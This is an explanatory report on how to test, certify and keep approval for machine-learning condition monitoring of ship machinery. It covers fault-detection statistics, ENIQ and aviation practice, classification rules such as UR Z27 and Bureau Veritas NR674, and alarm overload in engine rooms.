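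The fault tests lasted about 32 hours in total, all on a single engine. Each test ran from healthy to faulty, so a model could score well just by detecting how long the test had been running. Any split of the data also puts the same engine in both the training and test sets, which is the kind of leakage that inflated the bearing scores. The researchers offer the dataset as a benchmark for developing and comparing methods and say it does not replace data from ships. It is valuable for that purpose because public data on faulty marine engines barely existed before.

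### Ten out of ten

A supplier who reports that a system caught all ten faults in a test may still have a system that misses one in four. If the true detection rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* faults is *pⁿ*. The lowest detection rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a score 5 per cent of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

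For ten faults this gives 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74, a miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

| Faults caught | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 78% |
| 5 out of 5 | 45% |
| 10 out of 10 | 26% |
| 29 out of 29 | 10% |
| 59 out of 59 | 5% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 90 per cent of faults, a tester can check that it catches 29 out of 29. A system that detects only 90 per cent would pass this test 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹). With 28 faults, it would pass 5.2 per cent of the time, which is just over the 5 per cent limit. If the system misses one fault, the test needs 46 faults in total, and the system must catch the other 45.

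The faults have to be separate, so 29 recordings of the same damaged bearing count as one fault. A late alert counts as a miss. The result covers only the kinds of fault in the test. A ship that develops four faults a year would need more than seven years to have 29, and if only one of the four is a worn bearing, testing for worn bearings alone would take 29 ship-years. Even a large fleet won't reach that number for rare failures.

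### How nuclear inspectors deal with too few defects

Nuclear plants have the same problem with cracks in pipes and pressure vessels, and many check their inspection techniques using methods written by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) accepts that proof by statistics alone often requires too many defects. It combines trials on deliberately flawed test pieces with a technical justification, a written case based on physics, validated models, laboratory work and past experience. The justification must explain why a method that found the defects in the test pieces would also find the others that matter. An independent panel judges the case, and the approval holds only within stated limits, such as a range of defect sizes.

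Physical reasoning about a ship's bearings can supplement test results. If the system detects outer-ring damage from the frequency at which balls strike the pit, and that frequency stands out at every normal shaft speed, tests on 12 faults may be convincing. The same tests are much weaker evidence for a neural network that nobody can explain. ENIQ likewise expects machine learning to depend more on experiment than on physical reasoning.

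ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) remains on the network's list of recommended practices in 2026. It calls for developers to freeze the software before the test, so that the version in use is the one that passed, and to keep the qualification dataset separate from the data used in development. The system then undergoes one blind trial on unseen cases. The trial should include difficult defects, which for a machine-learning system may be types that were scarce in its training data, even if a human inspector would find them easy.

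ENIQ calls for this test even when a person examines everything and the software only gives a second opinion, because its results can influence the person. The same reason for testing applies on a ship where engineers still make their rounds. After a few quiet months, they may look less closely at a pump that the system reports as healthy.

Developers may keep training a second copy of the model on new inspections, but ENIQ bars the use of that copy's results until it has qualified. The guide to defect-recognition software from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) covers only systems whose code and settings stay fixed after qualification. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* also covers validation, for marine and offshore inspection, but is only advisory.

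### From the bench to silent running

The tests so far have used clean recordings. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, divides an aircraft monitoring system into sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action, and a bench test should cover all five stages. The tester can unplug a sensor, swap two cables, freeze a reading at its last value, cut the satellite link for two days and set one clock to the wrong time zone. In each case the system should report that it can no longer monitor the machine reliably, because continuing to show a normal status would be dangerous.

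The system is then run silently at sea, which means it receives live data but sends its alerts only to an engineer ashore. The engineer logs each alert before anyone opens the machine, and the crew maintains the ship as before. Hiding the alerts stops the crew from replacing a part before anyone knows whether it would have failed. The owner still needs a written rule requiring the engineer to call the ship after logging any alert that points to a fault that could stop the engine or hurt somebody.

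According to Rajamani, the most direct way to check a system's analysis is to compare it with what mechanics find when they take the part apart. Whoever examines the part should grade its condition without knowing whether the system sent an alert. The owner should also have mechanics examine some machines that triggered no alert, since any faults the system missed would be in those machines. Scheduled overhauls provide these examinations at little extra cost. In 2012, after a recommendation from accident investigators, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) revised its guidance on helicopter monitoring so that operators receive timely, detailed reports on the condition of removed components.

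Six months of silent running can measure the false-alert rate fairly well if they cover the ship's usual range of conditions. If the system gives no false alerts in *T* months, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* a month at 95 per cent confidence, which is one every two months for a six-month trial. A ship that has four real faults a year would have only about two in six months. Even if the system caught both, its true miss rate could be as high as 78 per cent at the same confidence, so silent running on one ship can't replace the earlier tests of detection.

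### Limited use and the helicopter example

In limited use, the crew sees the alerts and acts on them, but the old inspections continue in case the system misses a fault. The Japanese shipping company NYK took this kind of step in January 2021, when it signed an agreement to evaluate Wärtsilä's Expert Insight service on two gas carriers before deciding whether to adopt it across the fleet (PortNews' *Wärtsilä signs an agreement with NYK and MTI to evaluate Expert Insight* (2021)). Two ships are enough to find out whether the crew understands the alerts and has the tools to check them, but too few to measure how many faults the service catches.

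Helicopter monitoring systems have a more formal trial period. North Sea operators began monitoring vibration in rotors and gearboxes in the early 1990s, and Britain made it compulsory for larger passenger helicopters in 1999. *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (CAA, 2018; CAP 753) describes a "controlled service introduction", a period in service for checking anything that could not be verified beforehand. The CAA expects the parties to agree on the period's objectives before the initial approval, and the system's compliance remains conditional until they formally close the period. They can skip it if they already have enough representative evidence.

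Trials on ships would benefit from that condition. Without an agreed end, a trial can turn into normal use because nobody stopped it. An owner could require, for example, no more than two false alerts a month, a decision on every alert within 24 hours and a report on every part removed. The owner could also name the person who decides whether the trial has passed.

The CAA also distinguishes false alerts that are caught on further investigation from those that lead to unnecessary maintenance. A trial should count the two separately, because unnecessary maintenance costs much more than an investigation.

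Under American helicopter rules, an operator can seek "credit" for a monitoring system, which means permission to use it in place of an approved maintenance task. The operator must provide evidence for that specific use. According to Lougee (2002) in *HUMS*, the Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 29 requires the applicant to assess how serious a failure would be anywhere in the chain from the sensor to the computer on the ground, and to validate the techniques and rejection limits behind the credit. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation* lists the installation, the validation of the credit and the instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy as three separate things to prove, so an applicant who shows that the sensors are fitted correctly must still show that the algorithm works.

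Dempsey and Brandon discuss combining seeded faults with faults that the system has detected in service. This combination also suits ships, because seeded faults provide more test cases and faults from service show whether natural damage produces the same signals.

An owner can apply the idea of credit without a regulator. A system that only adds a warning to the existing inspections needs modest evidence. If the owner wants to open a pump every four years instead of every two, the system has to detect the faults that the skipped inspection would have found, and the tests should focus on those faults.

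### Wider use and continuous assurance

ENIQ expects a frozen model to perform in service as it did in the test, but conditions on a ship change when the owner switches fuel, a yard fits a new sensor, or the ship moves from the North Sea to the Gulf. ENIQ suggests watching the rate of false calls, because healthy readings far outnumber defects and problems with unfamiliar data will probably appear there first. On a ship, a jump from one false alert a month to five would be a reason to check the model before raising the threshold. A steady rate offers limited reassurance, since a dead sensor produces no false alerts.

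The classification society DNV argued in its March 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, that a one-time check is not enough for systems containing AI, because models, data and operating conditions all change. The paper calls for combining established assurance methods with MLOps, the routine work of releasing, monitoring and updating machine-learning models. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) also call for continuous monitoring.

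DNV's recommended practice for this work is DNV-RP-0671. DNV researcher Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* that, under this practice, the people responsible for a system state their claims about it and link each claim to evidence and assumptions. For a cooling pump, the claim might be that the system gives at least six weeks' warning of bearing wear. The evidence could be 29 detected faults and a year of silent running, and the assumption could be that the pump runs between 60 and 100 per cent of its rated speed. If the owner later slows the pump below that range to save energy, the assumption fails and everyone can see which claim needs new evidence.

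Several companies usually build and run a system, so each produces its own part of the argument, which DNV calls an assurance module. "Assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For example, if the model's supplier assumes that the vibration sensor is accurate to 2 per cent, the sensor's maker has to show that it is. After the model is retrained, the parties update the evidence. DNV contrasts this with a stamp that stays valid for, say, five years (DNV).

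The DNV practice sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the particular system. The owner and supplier still have to agree on how many faults the system may miss and how many tests are enough. A well-organised assurance argument doesn't remove the 26 per cent problem if it relies on only ten faults. DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in checks that never end. Its case for continued checking still holds for ships, because a test done before a change of fuel or software may no longer describe the system on board.

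The owner can maintain continuous assurance without repeating the whole programme every month, by replaying past faults through each new software version, repeating the bench test after changing a sensor, and returning to silent running after a major change to the engine. The owner should drop old inspections one at a time, so that if failures rise it is clear which one to restore.

### The 25 per cent figure

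Wider use should lead to fewer breakdowns. The best-known figure of this kind is Wärtsilä's claim, in a June 2026 white paper, that its customers cut unscheduled maintenance by an average of 25 per cent. Wärtsilä's summary of that paper, *Could AI and data help reduce downtime?* (2026), describes the figure as an average "across monitored operations". The summary doesn't state the number of ships, the period or what the company compared them with. It mentions six vessel examples but doesn't say whether the average comes from them.

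The paper also covers remote troubleshooting and the planning of maintenance intervals, so the figure may not come from predictive maintenance alone. In one case from Wärtsilä's *Expert insight*, the company's experts noticed abnormal oil pressure at a turbocharger on the shuttle tanker *Aurora Spirit* and sent instructions, and the crew found a failed bearing. Cases like this show that the service can catch a real fault, but a collection of successes leaves out any missed faults or false alerts.

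A before-and-after comparison could show a 25 per cent fall in unscheduled repairs even if the monitoring service had no effect, because owners are more likely to buy monitoring after a bad year. If a ship normally has nine unscheduled repairs a year but had twelve in the year before it joined, a return to nine is a 25 per cent fall.

Counting unscheduled repairs can also mislead, because once an alert leads the crew to book a pump repair for the next port, the job counts as scheduled. This is a real benefit if the pump would have failed at sea. But if the pump was healthy, the crew has done extra work that the count leaves out. A useful study would therefore also record total maintenance hours, spare parts, engine stoppages and days out of service.

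The fairest test would be to install the system on a group of similar ships and choose at random which crews see its alerts. On the other ships it would run silently, with the same rule for urgent faults. All the ships would have the same sensors, and nobody could give the alerts only to the best-run ones. An owner who can't equip the whole fleet at once could draw lots for the order of installation and compare the ships that have the system with those still waiting for it.

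Such a study needs more ships than most pilot projects have. If ships without visible alerts average nine unscheduled jobs a year each, the study would need about 25 ships in each group for a year, giving about 220 jobs in the group without alerts. It would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 25 per cent cut in jobs at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more ships if they differed much from one another. Wärtsilä has a large customer base and could run a study of that size more easily than almost any single owner.

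## Getting a classification society's approval and keeping it

An owner can use a monitoring system to plan repairs without class approval, as long as surveys continue as before. The owner needs approval to use the monitoring results to change what a surveyor inspects or how often. The common rule for this is UR Z27, which IACS adopted in July 2018.

An ordinary survey of the seawater pump means opening the casing once every five years to inspect the bearings, shaft and impeller. Under an approved scheme, good monitoring results can count towards the survey, and the pump can stay closed for longer if the maker's recommendations allow it. This saves little on a pump with a standby, but much more on machinery that the crew can open only by taking the ship out of service.

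The owner chooses which items to put in the scheme. Surveyors continue to inspect everything else in the usual way.

### The maintenance plan comes first

Besides the two traditional survey arrangements, Bureau Veritas describes the planned maintenance survey, in which each machine has its own maintenance schedule. The society approves the maintenance programme and then audits it, instead of inspecting every machine on a fixed list. IACS (2018) sets the common terms in another requirement, UR Z20. The intervals between overhauls can come from the maker's recommendations, the operator's documented experience and condition monitoring.

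Only ships with an approved planned maintenance scheme can use Z27. An owner without one can apply to Bureau Veritas for both at once, but the society has to approve the planned maintenance scheme first. A company that can't show when it last overhauled a pump therefore has to bring its records up to date before it can get approval to overhaul the pump less often.

### What UR Z27 requires

A unified requirement such as Z27 is a minimum that IACS member societies write into their own rules. Z27 covers schemes approved from 1 January 2020. According to a notice from IACS (2026), as of July 2025 no society had filed a reservation against Z27 and no revision was waiting to take effect. Bureau Veritas' *NR467 Rules for the Classification of Steel Ships Main Changes* (2026) mentions no new version of Z27 in the July 2026 edition, so the 2018 text still appears to be current.

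Its central test is whether the monitoring system gives at least as much confidence in the machinery's condition as traditional survey techniques do, and whether the maintenance scheme gives at least as much confidence as traditional maintenance. IACS doesn't define confidence or say how to measure it.

Z27 normally ties alert limits to the maker's guidelines or a recognised standard. It makes an exception for machine-learning software, but the society still considers the maker's figures when it approves the software. If the maker recommends renewing a bearing at 16,000 hours and the model would let it run to 24,000, the supplier should expect to justify the extra 8,000 hours with evidence that the model detects wear in bearings of that age.

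The exception is one short paragraph that doesn't set a number of test faults or cover retraining. IACS leaves the approval procedure to each society, so two societies could ask for quite different evidence about the same product.

### The chief engineer's duty

Z27 puts the chief engineer in charge of the scheme on board. The chief engineer reports overhauls of the machines the scheme covers and controls who may update the maintenance programme. Everyone who works on the scheme must be suitably qualified. A note adds that monitoring doesn't replace routine surveillance or the chief engineer's responsibility to make decisions using their own judgement.

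This means that a chief engineer who hears a knock from a pump can open it even if the system reports it as healthy, and shouldn't wait for an alert. The duty is harder to carry out when a supplier has built the model and runs it ashore, because the chief engineer is then in charge of a model that nobody on board can examine. Bureau Veritas partly addresses this by requiring an onboard screen showing the system's assessments, breakdowns and log. The chief engineer must also have access to the baseline, the limits and the uncertainty around each diagnosis or forecast. With these, an engineer can check whether an alert is plausible, but not whether the model works in general.

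### Three kinds of visit

| Visit | When | What the surveyor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Installation survey | When the equipment is in place | That the installation follows class rules; the crew or supplier also takes baseline readings |
| Implementation survey | At least six months later, but no later than the first annual class survey | That the scheme runs as approved, the crew can operate it, and it has coped with any failures so far |
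| Annual audit | Each year, with the annual class survey | Records, breakdowns, changed limits, sensor calibration and the general state of the machinery |

The scheme goes into service after the implementation survey, which must take place at least six months after the installation survey and no later than the first annual survey. If the installation survey is in February and the annual survey is due in November, the implementation survey can take place from August to November. If the installation survey is in August, the six months end in February, after the annual survey, so the two conditions conflict if read literally. An owner can avoid the problem by installing the equipment soon after an annual survey or by asking the society beforehand which annual survey it will treat as the first.

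Six months is long enough to see whether people take the readings, answer the alerts and keep the records, but, as with silent running, it is too short to show how many faults the system misses.

At the annual audit, the surveyor can also ask for function tests, take random check readings or carry out a confirmatory survey. The owner has to give the surveyor written details of every breakdown. Where possible, the owner must also keep damaged parts, which can show more about the system than a year of graphs, on board until the surveyor has seen them.

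The society can test or open a machine at any time, whatever the monitoring results, so an owner can't count on the savings from monitoring and should keep the tools and spares needed to open the machine. The society can also cancel the arrangement if the records or the general condition of the machinery are poor. It has to reconsider the approval when the ship is sold, changes manager or moves to another society. Before paying extra for a ship with approved monitoring, a buyer should ask the society whether the approval will continue.

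### How Bureau Veritas approves a predictive system

Bureau Veritas' rule note NR674 contains the detailed rules that Z27 leaves out, and NI684 gives supporting guidance. Both date from July 2024 and are still the current editions in Bureau Veritas' list, *Rules for classification, Rule Notes and Guidance Notes*, which already includes the July 2026 ship rules.

A ship in the scheme gets a class notation, a short code that records what the society has approved. The code for condition-based maintenance is CBM. Bureau Veritas may assign it in square brackets, as [CBM], once it has received the general documents, and removes the brackets only after a successful implementation survey. A charterer who sees [CBM] in a ship's particulars can therefore infer that the application is still in progress.

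The notation becomes CBM-P if the scheme includes at least one predictive system. A ship with machine learning on a single generator can therefore carry the same notation as one with it throughout the engine room, and only the equipment list shows the difference.

#### The maker's consent

Bureau Veritas expects the equipment maker to develop the predictive system for its own machines. Any other developer must get a written statement from the maker recognising that the system may be an alternative to the maker's maintenance recommendations.

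The company that operates the system needs approval as a service supplier. The society again expects the applicant to be the maker or a company the maker has delegated. Bureau Veritas' *Approval of Service Suppliers* (2026) requires any other applicant to have the maker's written agreement. An independent firm may therefore need the maker's consent twice, once for the system and once for the service.

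This rule makes sense because the maker usually knows its machines best. But many makers also sell monitoring systems, and the rule lets them refuse a competitor. An owner with machinery from a dozen makers could need a dozen statements for one independent system. It is sensible to ask for these statements before signing the contract, because without them the system can still warn the crew but can't earn survey credit from Bureau Veritas.

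The service supplier's staff also need qualifications. For established techniques such as vibration analysis, Bureau Veritas refers to ISO 18436, which grades people by category. A person who takes measurements needs Category I or an equivalent, an analyst Category II and a supervisor Category III, although an analyst with 30 months' experience may also supervise. For model developers, where no suitable standard exists, the supplier proposes its own training and documents each person's education, projects and experience.

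#### Risks and failure modes

The supplier lists the machines and failure modes that the system covers, and should describe how serious each failure would be for the machine and the ship. Bureau Veritas treats predictive systems as new technology, and the opening section of NR674 calls for a risk analysis. The detailed section requires one only if Bureau Veritas asks for it, but a supplier would do well to prepare one anyway.

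The analysis covers how the monitoring system itself could cause harm, for instance by overloading a network that other equipment uses. The supplier can reduce a risk by changing the design, such as by adding a second sensor or an extra power supply, or by setting a procedure. If a model can't judge the pump below half speed, the procedure might have the crew take a vibration reading with a portable instrument every week that the ship steams slowly. These procedures go into the scheme's handbook, and surveyors can check that the crew follows them.

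#### Why an anomaly isn't enough

An anomaly detector learns how a machine behaves when healthy and reports departures from that behaviour. Bureau Veritas accepts that this can reveal a failure early but doesn't consider it enough information to recommend maintenance. A pump's readings, for example, may be unusual because of a worn bearing, a half-closed valve or a loose sensor, and each needs different work.

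The society therefore requires another monitoring technique alongside the detector. It can be a fixed system with ordinary limits, a portable instrument or laboratory analysis. The supplier must have approval for that technique too, and the screen has to show which further checks will determine the cause of an anomaly. For the pump, the detector might report an anomaly and display a request for a vibration spectrum. If the spectrum has a peak at the frequency of outer-ring damage, the analyst can recommend a new bearing. If it doesn't, the crew checks for a half-closed valve or a loose sensor before opening anything.

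This rule adds to the cost of a product that detects anomalies with sensors already on board. The product itself needs no new equipment, but an owner who wants survey credit also has to pay for the second technique and for people qualified to use it.

#### Simulated faults and a lost connection

Before approval, the supplier puts the system into a test mode, feeds it simulated developing faults and compares its condition report with the expected result. Bureau Veritas also checks the maintenance recommendations, the time series and the calibration status of the sensors. NR674 doesn't specify how many faults to simulate or set a pass mark. Testing three faults of the supplier's own choosing can show that data pass correctly through the system and produce a sensible report, but an owner still needs the larger tests to establish a detection rate.

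The system must also keep working on board when it loses contact with shore, and give the crew enough information to maintain the machine. A model that runs only in the cloud would leave them with an old result and no way to update it. The supplier could install a copy of the model on the ship, or have the system use fixed limits and recent trends until the connection returns. Either way, the system should show the crew that shore experts are no longer monitoring the machine. NR674 doesn't state how long the system must work without shore contact, so the owner should specify a period that matches the ship's longest likely loss of contact.

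### After the approval

The conditions for keeping approval mostly deal with gradual changes that make the system on board differ from the one the society approved. A sensor may lose accuracy, a supplier may update the software, or the owner may change how the ship runs.

#### Failed sensors

Permanently installed systems that use ordinary limits must check themselves for faults. Bureau Veritas lists missing values, readings outside the sensor's range, sudden jumps, expired calibration and values that never change. The system must also detect power loss, network failure, a nearly full storage device and a clock that has lost its time signal. It sets off an alarm and records the failure. When nothing is wrong, it shows a signal such as a green light, so that nobody mistakes a blank screen for normal operation.

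The section on predictive systems doesn't repeat this list, although it requires a process for data quality and a display of breakdowns. An owner should ask for the same checks on predictive systems, since a model will produce a normal-looking forecast even when a sensor is frozen.

Bureau Veritas also recommends that no interruption in monitoring last more than 90 days. That is too long for some faults. If a bearing fault becomes detectable eight weeks before failure, it could appear and cause the bearing to fail before monitoring resumes. The owner should set a shorter limit for each failure mode and have the crew take manual readings during any interruption.

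#### Drift and retraining

A model can also become less accurate while every sensor works correctly. Suppose a change of fuel raises a healthy engine's exhaust temperature by 8 degrees. A model trained on the old fuel will show a residual of 8 degrees from then on. Engineers call this kind of change drift. The resulting false alerts may tempt someone to raise the threshold, which would also hide an 8-degree rise caused by a fault.

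Retraining the model on the new fuel is a better remedy. But because Bureau Veritas requires a full redevelopment each time and discourages continuous learning, some models will stay out of date. A supplier with a separate model for each of 500 ships would have to redevelop many of them when a popular fuel changes, and may put it off. NR674 doesn't specify whether a retrained model needs new approval. The owner, supplier and society should agree at the start whether it does and what change will trigger retraining, such as a residual that stays above a set level on several healthy engines at once.

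#### New baselines

The Bureau Veritas rule on new baselines covers changes in operation but doesn't mention overhauls, which can change a pump just as much. For example, new bearings and a rebalanced impeller may lower its healthy vibration from 3.0 to 2.2. If the system keeps the old baseline and warns at 1.0 above it, the vibration has to rise by 1.8 to trigger a warning.

The old baseline is still useful after an overhaul. If a pump's vibration after three successive overhauls is 2.2, 2.7 and 3.3, the pump looks healthy against each new baseline, but the rise suggests that the shaft or foundation is getting worse. IACS requires the ship to keep the original baseline and all monitoring data since the machine was last opened.

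#### Versions and records

Bureau Veritas requires suppliers to keep the original models, regular version-marked backups, the performance indicators and the data used to improve the system. Suppliers must keep these available for five years. If a bearing fails in August after the supplier replaced the model in July, an investigator can use the backups to run the same readings through both versions and check whether the old one would have detected the fault.

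Five years of storage may be too short for the machines that benefit most from the scheme. If monitoring allows a pump to stay closed for seven years, the ship needs all seven years of readings, because the rule covers data since the last opening. The owner should therefore keep the data until the next opening, and for at least five years. The contract should also state who holds the records if the supplier changes. According to Bureau Veritas, approved suppliers archive their analysis reports for five years only if the owner agrees.

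Each year the owner gives the surveyor a report that rates every monitored item at one of three condition levels, from good to critical. The summary table shows only the worst level in each quarter, so a pump that spent one day at the middle level looks the same as one that spent 80 days at it. The surveyor therefore also needs the trend, which Bureau Veritas requires for any item outside its limits. The report must also describe breakdowns, repairs and any developing failure that the scheme did not manage. In Bureau Veritas's sample table, the calibration of a turbocharger's sensor is overdue, and a surveyor should ask about that before looking at the condition levels.

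### What other societies offer

Lloyd's Register completely revised its procedure for planned maintenance and condition monitoring in 2026. About 95 per cent of the machinery on its class list is now eligible for the scheme, excluding pressure vessels and safety-critical equipment. Items in the scheme no longer have individual due dates, so they can't become overdue. Surveyors still check about 20 per cent of them each year, a rate that would cover every item once in five years. They review the records, then examine and test the machine from the outside. The society started moving ships to the new survey codes in July 2026 and expected the move to take six to nine months, so ships with the same approval may have different codes into 2027.

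ABS has worked with owners on preventive maintenance since 1978. Its January 2023 guide to machinery reliability starts with an analysis of how equipment fails and then, like Z27, has an implementation survey and a yearly confirmation. The programme in ABS's *Guide for Condition Based Program for Government Vessels* (2022) goes further by using a risk model to continually update each ship's survey plan, but it applies only to government vessels.

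According to MarineLink's *ClassNK Updates Condition Based Maintenance Guidelines* (2021), ClassNK published its first guidelines on replacing periodic overhaul inspections with condition-based maintenance in 2019, amended its rules in 2020 and issued a second edition of the guidelines in May 2021. DNV's *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM)* (undated) describes a survey arrangement that combines scheduled and predictive maintenance.

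Societies can differ on boiler surveys even under common rules. In the July 2025 notice from IACS, both ABS and DNV reserve the right to let the chief engineer carry out part of a boiler survey that the common rule gives to a surveyor. DNV allows this only for ships with an extra notation, which requires approval of the boiler's design, closer monitoring of its water and a yearly internal inspection by the chief engineer. ABS lists no such conditions in the notice. An owner comparing societies should therefore ask which machines each one will leave unopened at survey, and on what conditions.

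### A scorecard for one year

Bureau Veritas requires predictive systems to have performance indicators, with a target for each, but sets no minimum values. The table applies its indicators to an invented ship, whose system monitors 40 items for a year, or 480 item-months. The system sends 16 alerts, four of them for real faults, and misses one other fault. Each of the four correct alerts falls in the same item-month as its fault, and no other alerts or faults share an item-month.

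| Indicator | Invented result | Invented target |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults found in time | 4 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 |
| Healthy item-months without an alert | 463 of 475 (97.5%) | At least 95% |
| False alerts | 12 | At most 12 |
| Missed faults | 1 | At most 1 |
| Alerts per item per year | 16 / 40 = 0.4 | At most 0.5 |
| Repairs after a failure, per item per year | 2 / 40 = 0.05 | At most 0.05 |
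| Time out of service | 700 of 350,400 hours (0.2%) | At most 0.5% |
| Time outside the maker's recommended limits | 24 of 480 item-months (5%) | At most 10% |

The system meets every target, but the supplier proposed the targets. The system would have failed if the owner had required it to detect nine faults in ten. Counting healthy hours instead of healthy months would also raise the 97.5 per cent figure above 99.99 per cent with the same 12 false alerts.

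The crew made two repairs after failures, but the table lists only one missed fault because the other failure, a loose motor terminal, was not a failure mode the system covered. Leaving it out is fair when judging the model. An owner who wants to know how well the scheme protects the ship should include it, which lowers the result to four out of six faults detected.

Even catching four out of five faults is weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 34 per cent. If 12 similar ships together caught 48 of 60 faults, the lower limit would rise to about 70 per cent. The supplier can combine the ships' results only if they all ran the same version of the model, which is another reason to record versions.

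The last row, which counts the time the owner relied on monitoring instead of the maker's advice, deserves the most attention at an audit. If the missed fault occurred on a pump that was past its recommended overhaul, the scheduled work might have prevented it, and the approval itself is in doubt. If the overhaul was not yet due, the traditional schedule would probably have missed the fault as well.

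Bureau Veritas wants the indicators to reflect the true condition of the machinery. The main benefit of approval is having to open fewer machines, but opening a machine without alerts is the only way to confirm that it was healthy. Fewer openings therefore leave less evidence that the scheme works. The owner can limit this problem by opening a few randomly chosen machines without alerts each year and adding the findings to the scorecard.

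### Can anyone measure "equal confidence"?

Comparing monitoring with a traditional survey requires the detection rate of both. Neither Z27 nor the two Bureau Veritas documents give a rate for the traditional survey, but it is possible to estimate one, because a survey every five years can find a fault only if the fault is present and visible on the day of the survey.

Suppose an engineer who opens a pump recognises 90 per cent of visible faults, and faults start at random times. Five years is 260 weeks. If a bearing fault is visible for only 8 weeks before failure, the survey finds this share of such faults:

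8 / 260 × 0.9 ≈ 3 per cent

The table repeats the calculation for slower faults and compares the results with an imagined monitoring system. All the figures are invented.

| Fault in the pump | Visible for | Five-yearly survey finds | Monitoring finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 8 weeks | 3% | 80% |
| Eroded impeller | 2 years | 36% | 60% |
| Corroded casing | 4 years | 72% | 0% |

If a fleet has 20 bearing faults, five eroded impellers and five corroded casings, the surveys find about six of the 30 faults and the monitoring finds 19. Monitoring gives far more confidence by that count, but it misses every corroded casing, and a seawater pump that bursts can flood the engine room. Whether monitoring gives "equivalent or greater" confidence depends on whether the society averages over all faults or considers each kind separately, and Z27 allows either reading.

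The comparison is rough because crews find many faults on their rounds under both arrangements, and opening a healthy pump can introduce new ones. Still, it would make any disagreement between an owner and a surveyor more specific.

A classification society has reasons to rely on a surveyor's judgement instead of requiring a set detection rate. Such a rate would be almost impossible to verify on one ship, and suppliers would soon learn to choose easy faults for the test. A surveyor can also take account of a careful crew, a good maintenance history or a standby pump, which a single percentage doesn't reflect. In practice, the society relies on the maker's consent, qualified staff, recorded failures, yearly audits and the right to open the machine. These checks can reveal that a scheme is badly run, but they are less likely to reveal that a well-run scheme can't detect one important fault.

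Considering each failure mode separately would close much of that gap without a universal pass mark. The owner would ask for credit only for faults the system can detect, and keep an inspection for the others. For the pump, the bearings could stay closed as long as their vibration is normal, while a technician still measures the casing from the outside with an ultrasonic probe, without stopping the ship. The claims and evidence in DNV-RP-0671 are one way to write down such an agreement.

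## Presenting alerts to the crew and acting on them

Even with an approved system, someone on board has to notice an alert about the pump, judge it and act on it. That person may work in an engine control room where a hundred alarms already go off every hour.

### The alarms crews already get

Lloyd's Register has studied alarm load twice. For the first study, *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) report in a later paper with the same title that 34 of them were engineers and that the researchers chose ships with good safety records, so the rest of the fleet may well be worse. The engineers said that only 32 per cent of their ten most typical alarms required action, and 53 per cent said that in a major upset they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read them.

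Operators in industrial control rooms made the same complaint in the 1990s. In a British survey, they estimated that 26 per cent of typical alarms needed action, close to the 29 per cent estimated by engineers and bridge officers together.

The second study, Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), analysed 40 million events from 11 ships. They cover just over 2,000 days, an average of more than 800 events an hour. That is far above the alarm rate of even the noisiest ship, so most of the events can't be separate alarms.

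Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22. Their estimate may have matched the number they noticed. When researchers watched a cruise ship leave port, they observed 42 alarms, but the log recorded 106. Some of the alarms they didn't observe had coincided with another alarm. The watchkeeper had silenced others without acknowledging them, and on that system a silenced alarm doesn't sound again.

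The watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that engineers told the researchers this was common practice. Silencing stops a chattering alarm, but the crew then gets no second warning if the condition becomes serious.

A simple formula shows why people do it. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from an association of industrial equipment users, multiplies the rate of alarms *R* by the average time *T* needed for each one:

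workload = R × T

If one engineer spent 30 seconds on each alarm, 105 alarms an hour would take up 88 per cent of their time. On cruise ships, many alarms have nothing to do with propulsion. One ship's spa pool treatment plant set off 97,215 alarms in 2023, and an engineer described operators taking turns to sit and mute them.

Alarms also wake crew members. On five ships with unattended machinery spaces, at least one alarm sounded between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on about 63 per cent of nights. The ships varied widely, from a chemical tanker with 6 per cent of nights alarm-free to an offshore supply vessel with 70 per cent.

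### Where the target of 30 an hour comes from

Fewer than half the ships met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. The number appears in IEC 62682, an international standard for alarm systems in process plants, but not as a target for the average. The 2014 edition, which Lloyd's Register used, sets these targets for each operator's console:

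| Measure | Target | Ships in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms an hour | About 6, with about 12 the most that is manageable | 105 and 77 on two cruise ships; two ferries met the target |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | About 1% | Fewer than half met the reported benchmark of 30 an hour |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | From 21 on a product tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | 5% at most | From 12% to 90% |

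An hour with 30 alarms is a busy one, and a ship should have only about seven busier hours a month. An owner should judge the ship's average against 6 and 12 alarms an hour, because a ship that averaged 29 would pass an "under 30" test with more than twice the load that is manageable under the standard.

Even 6 alarms an hour is too many for a ship whose engineers are asleep, because it would mean 48 in an eight-hour night. The standard is intended mainly for control rooms where somebody is always on duty.

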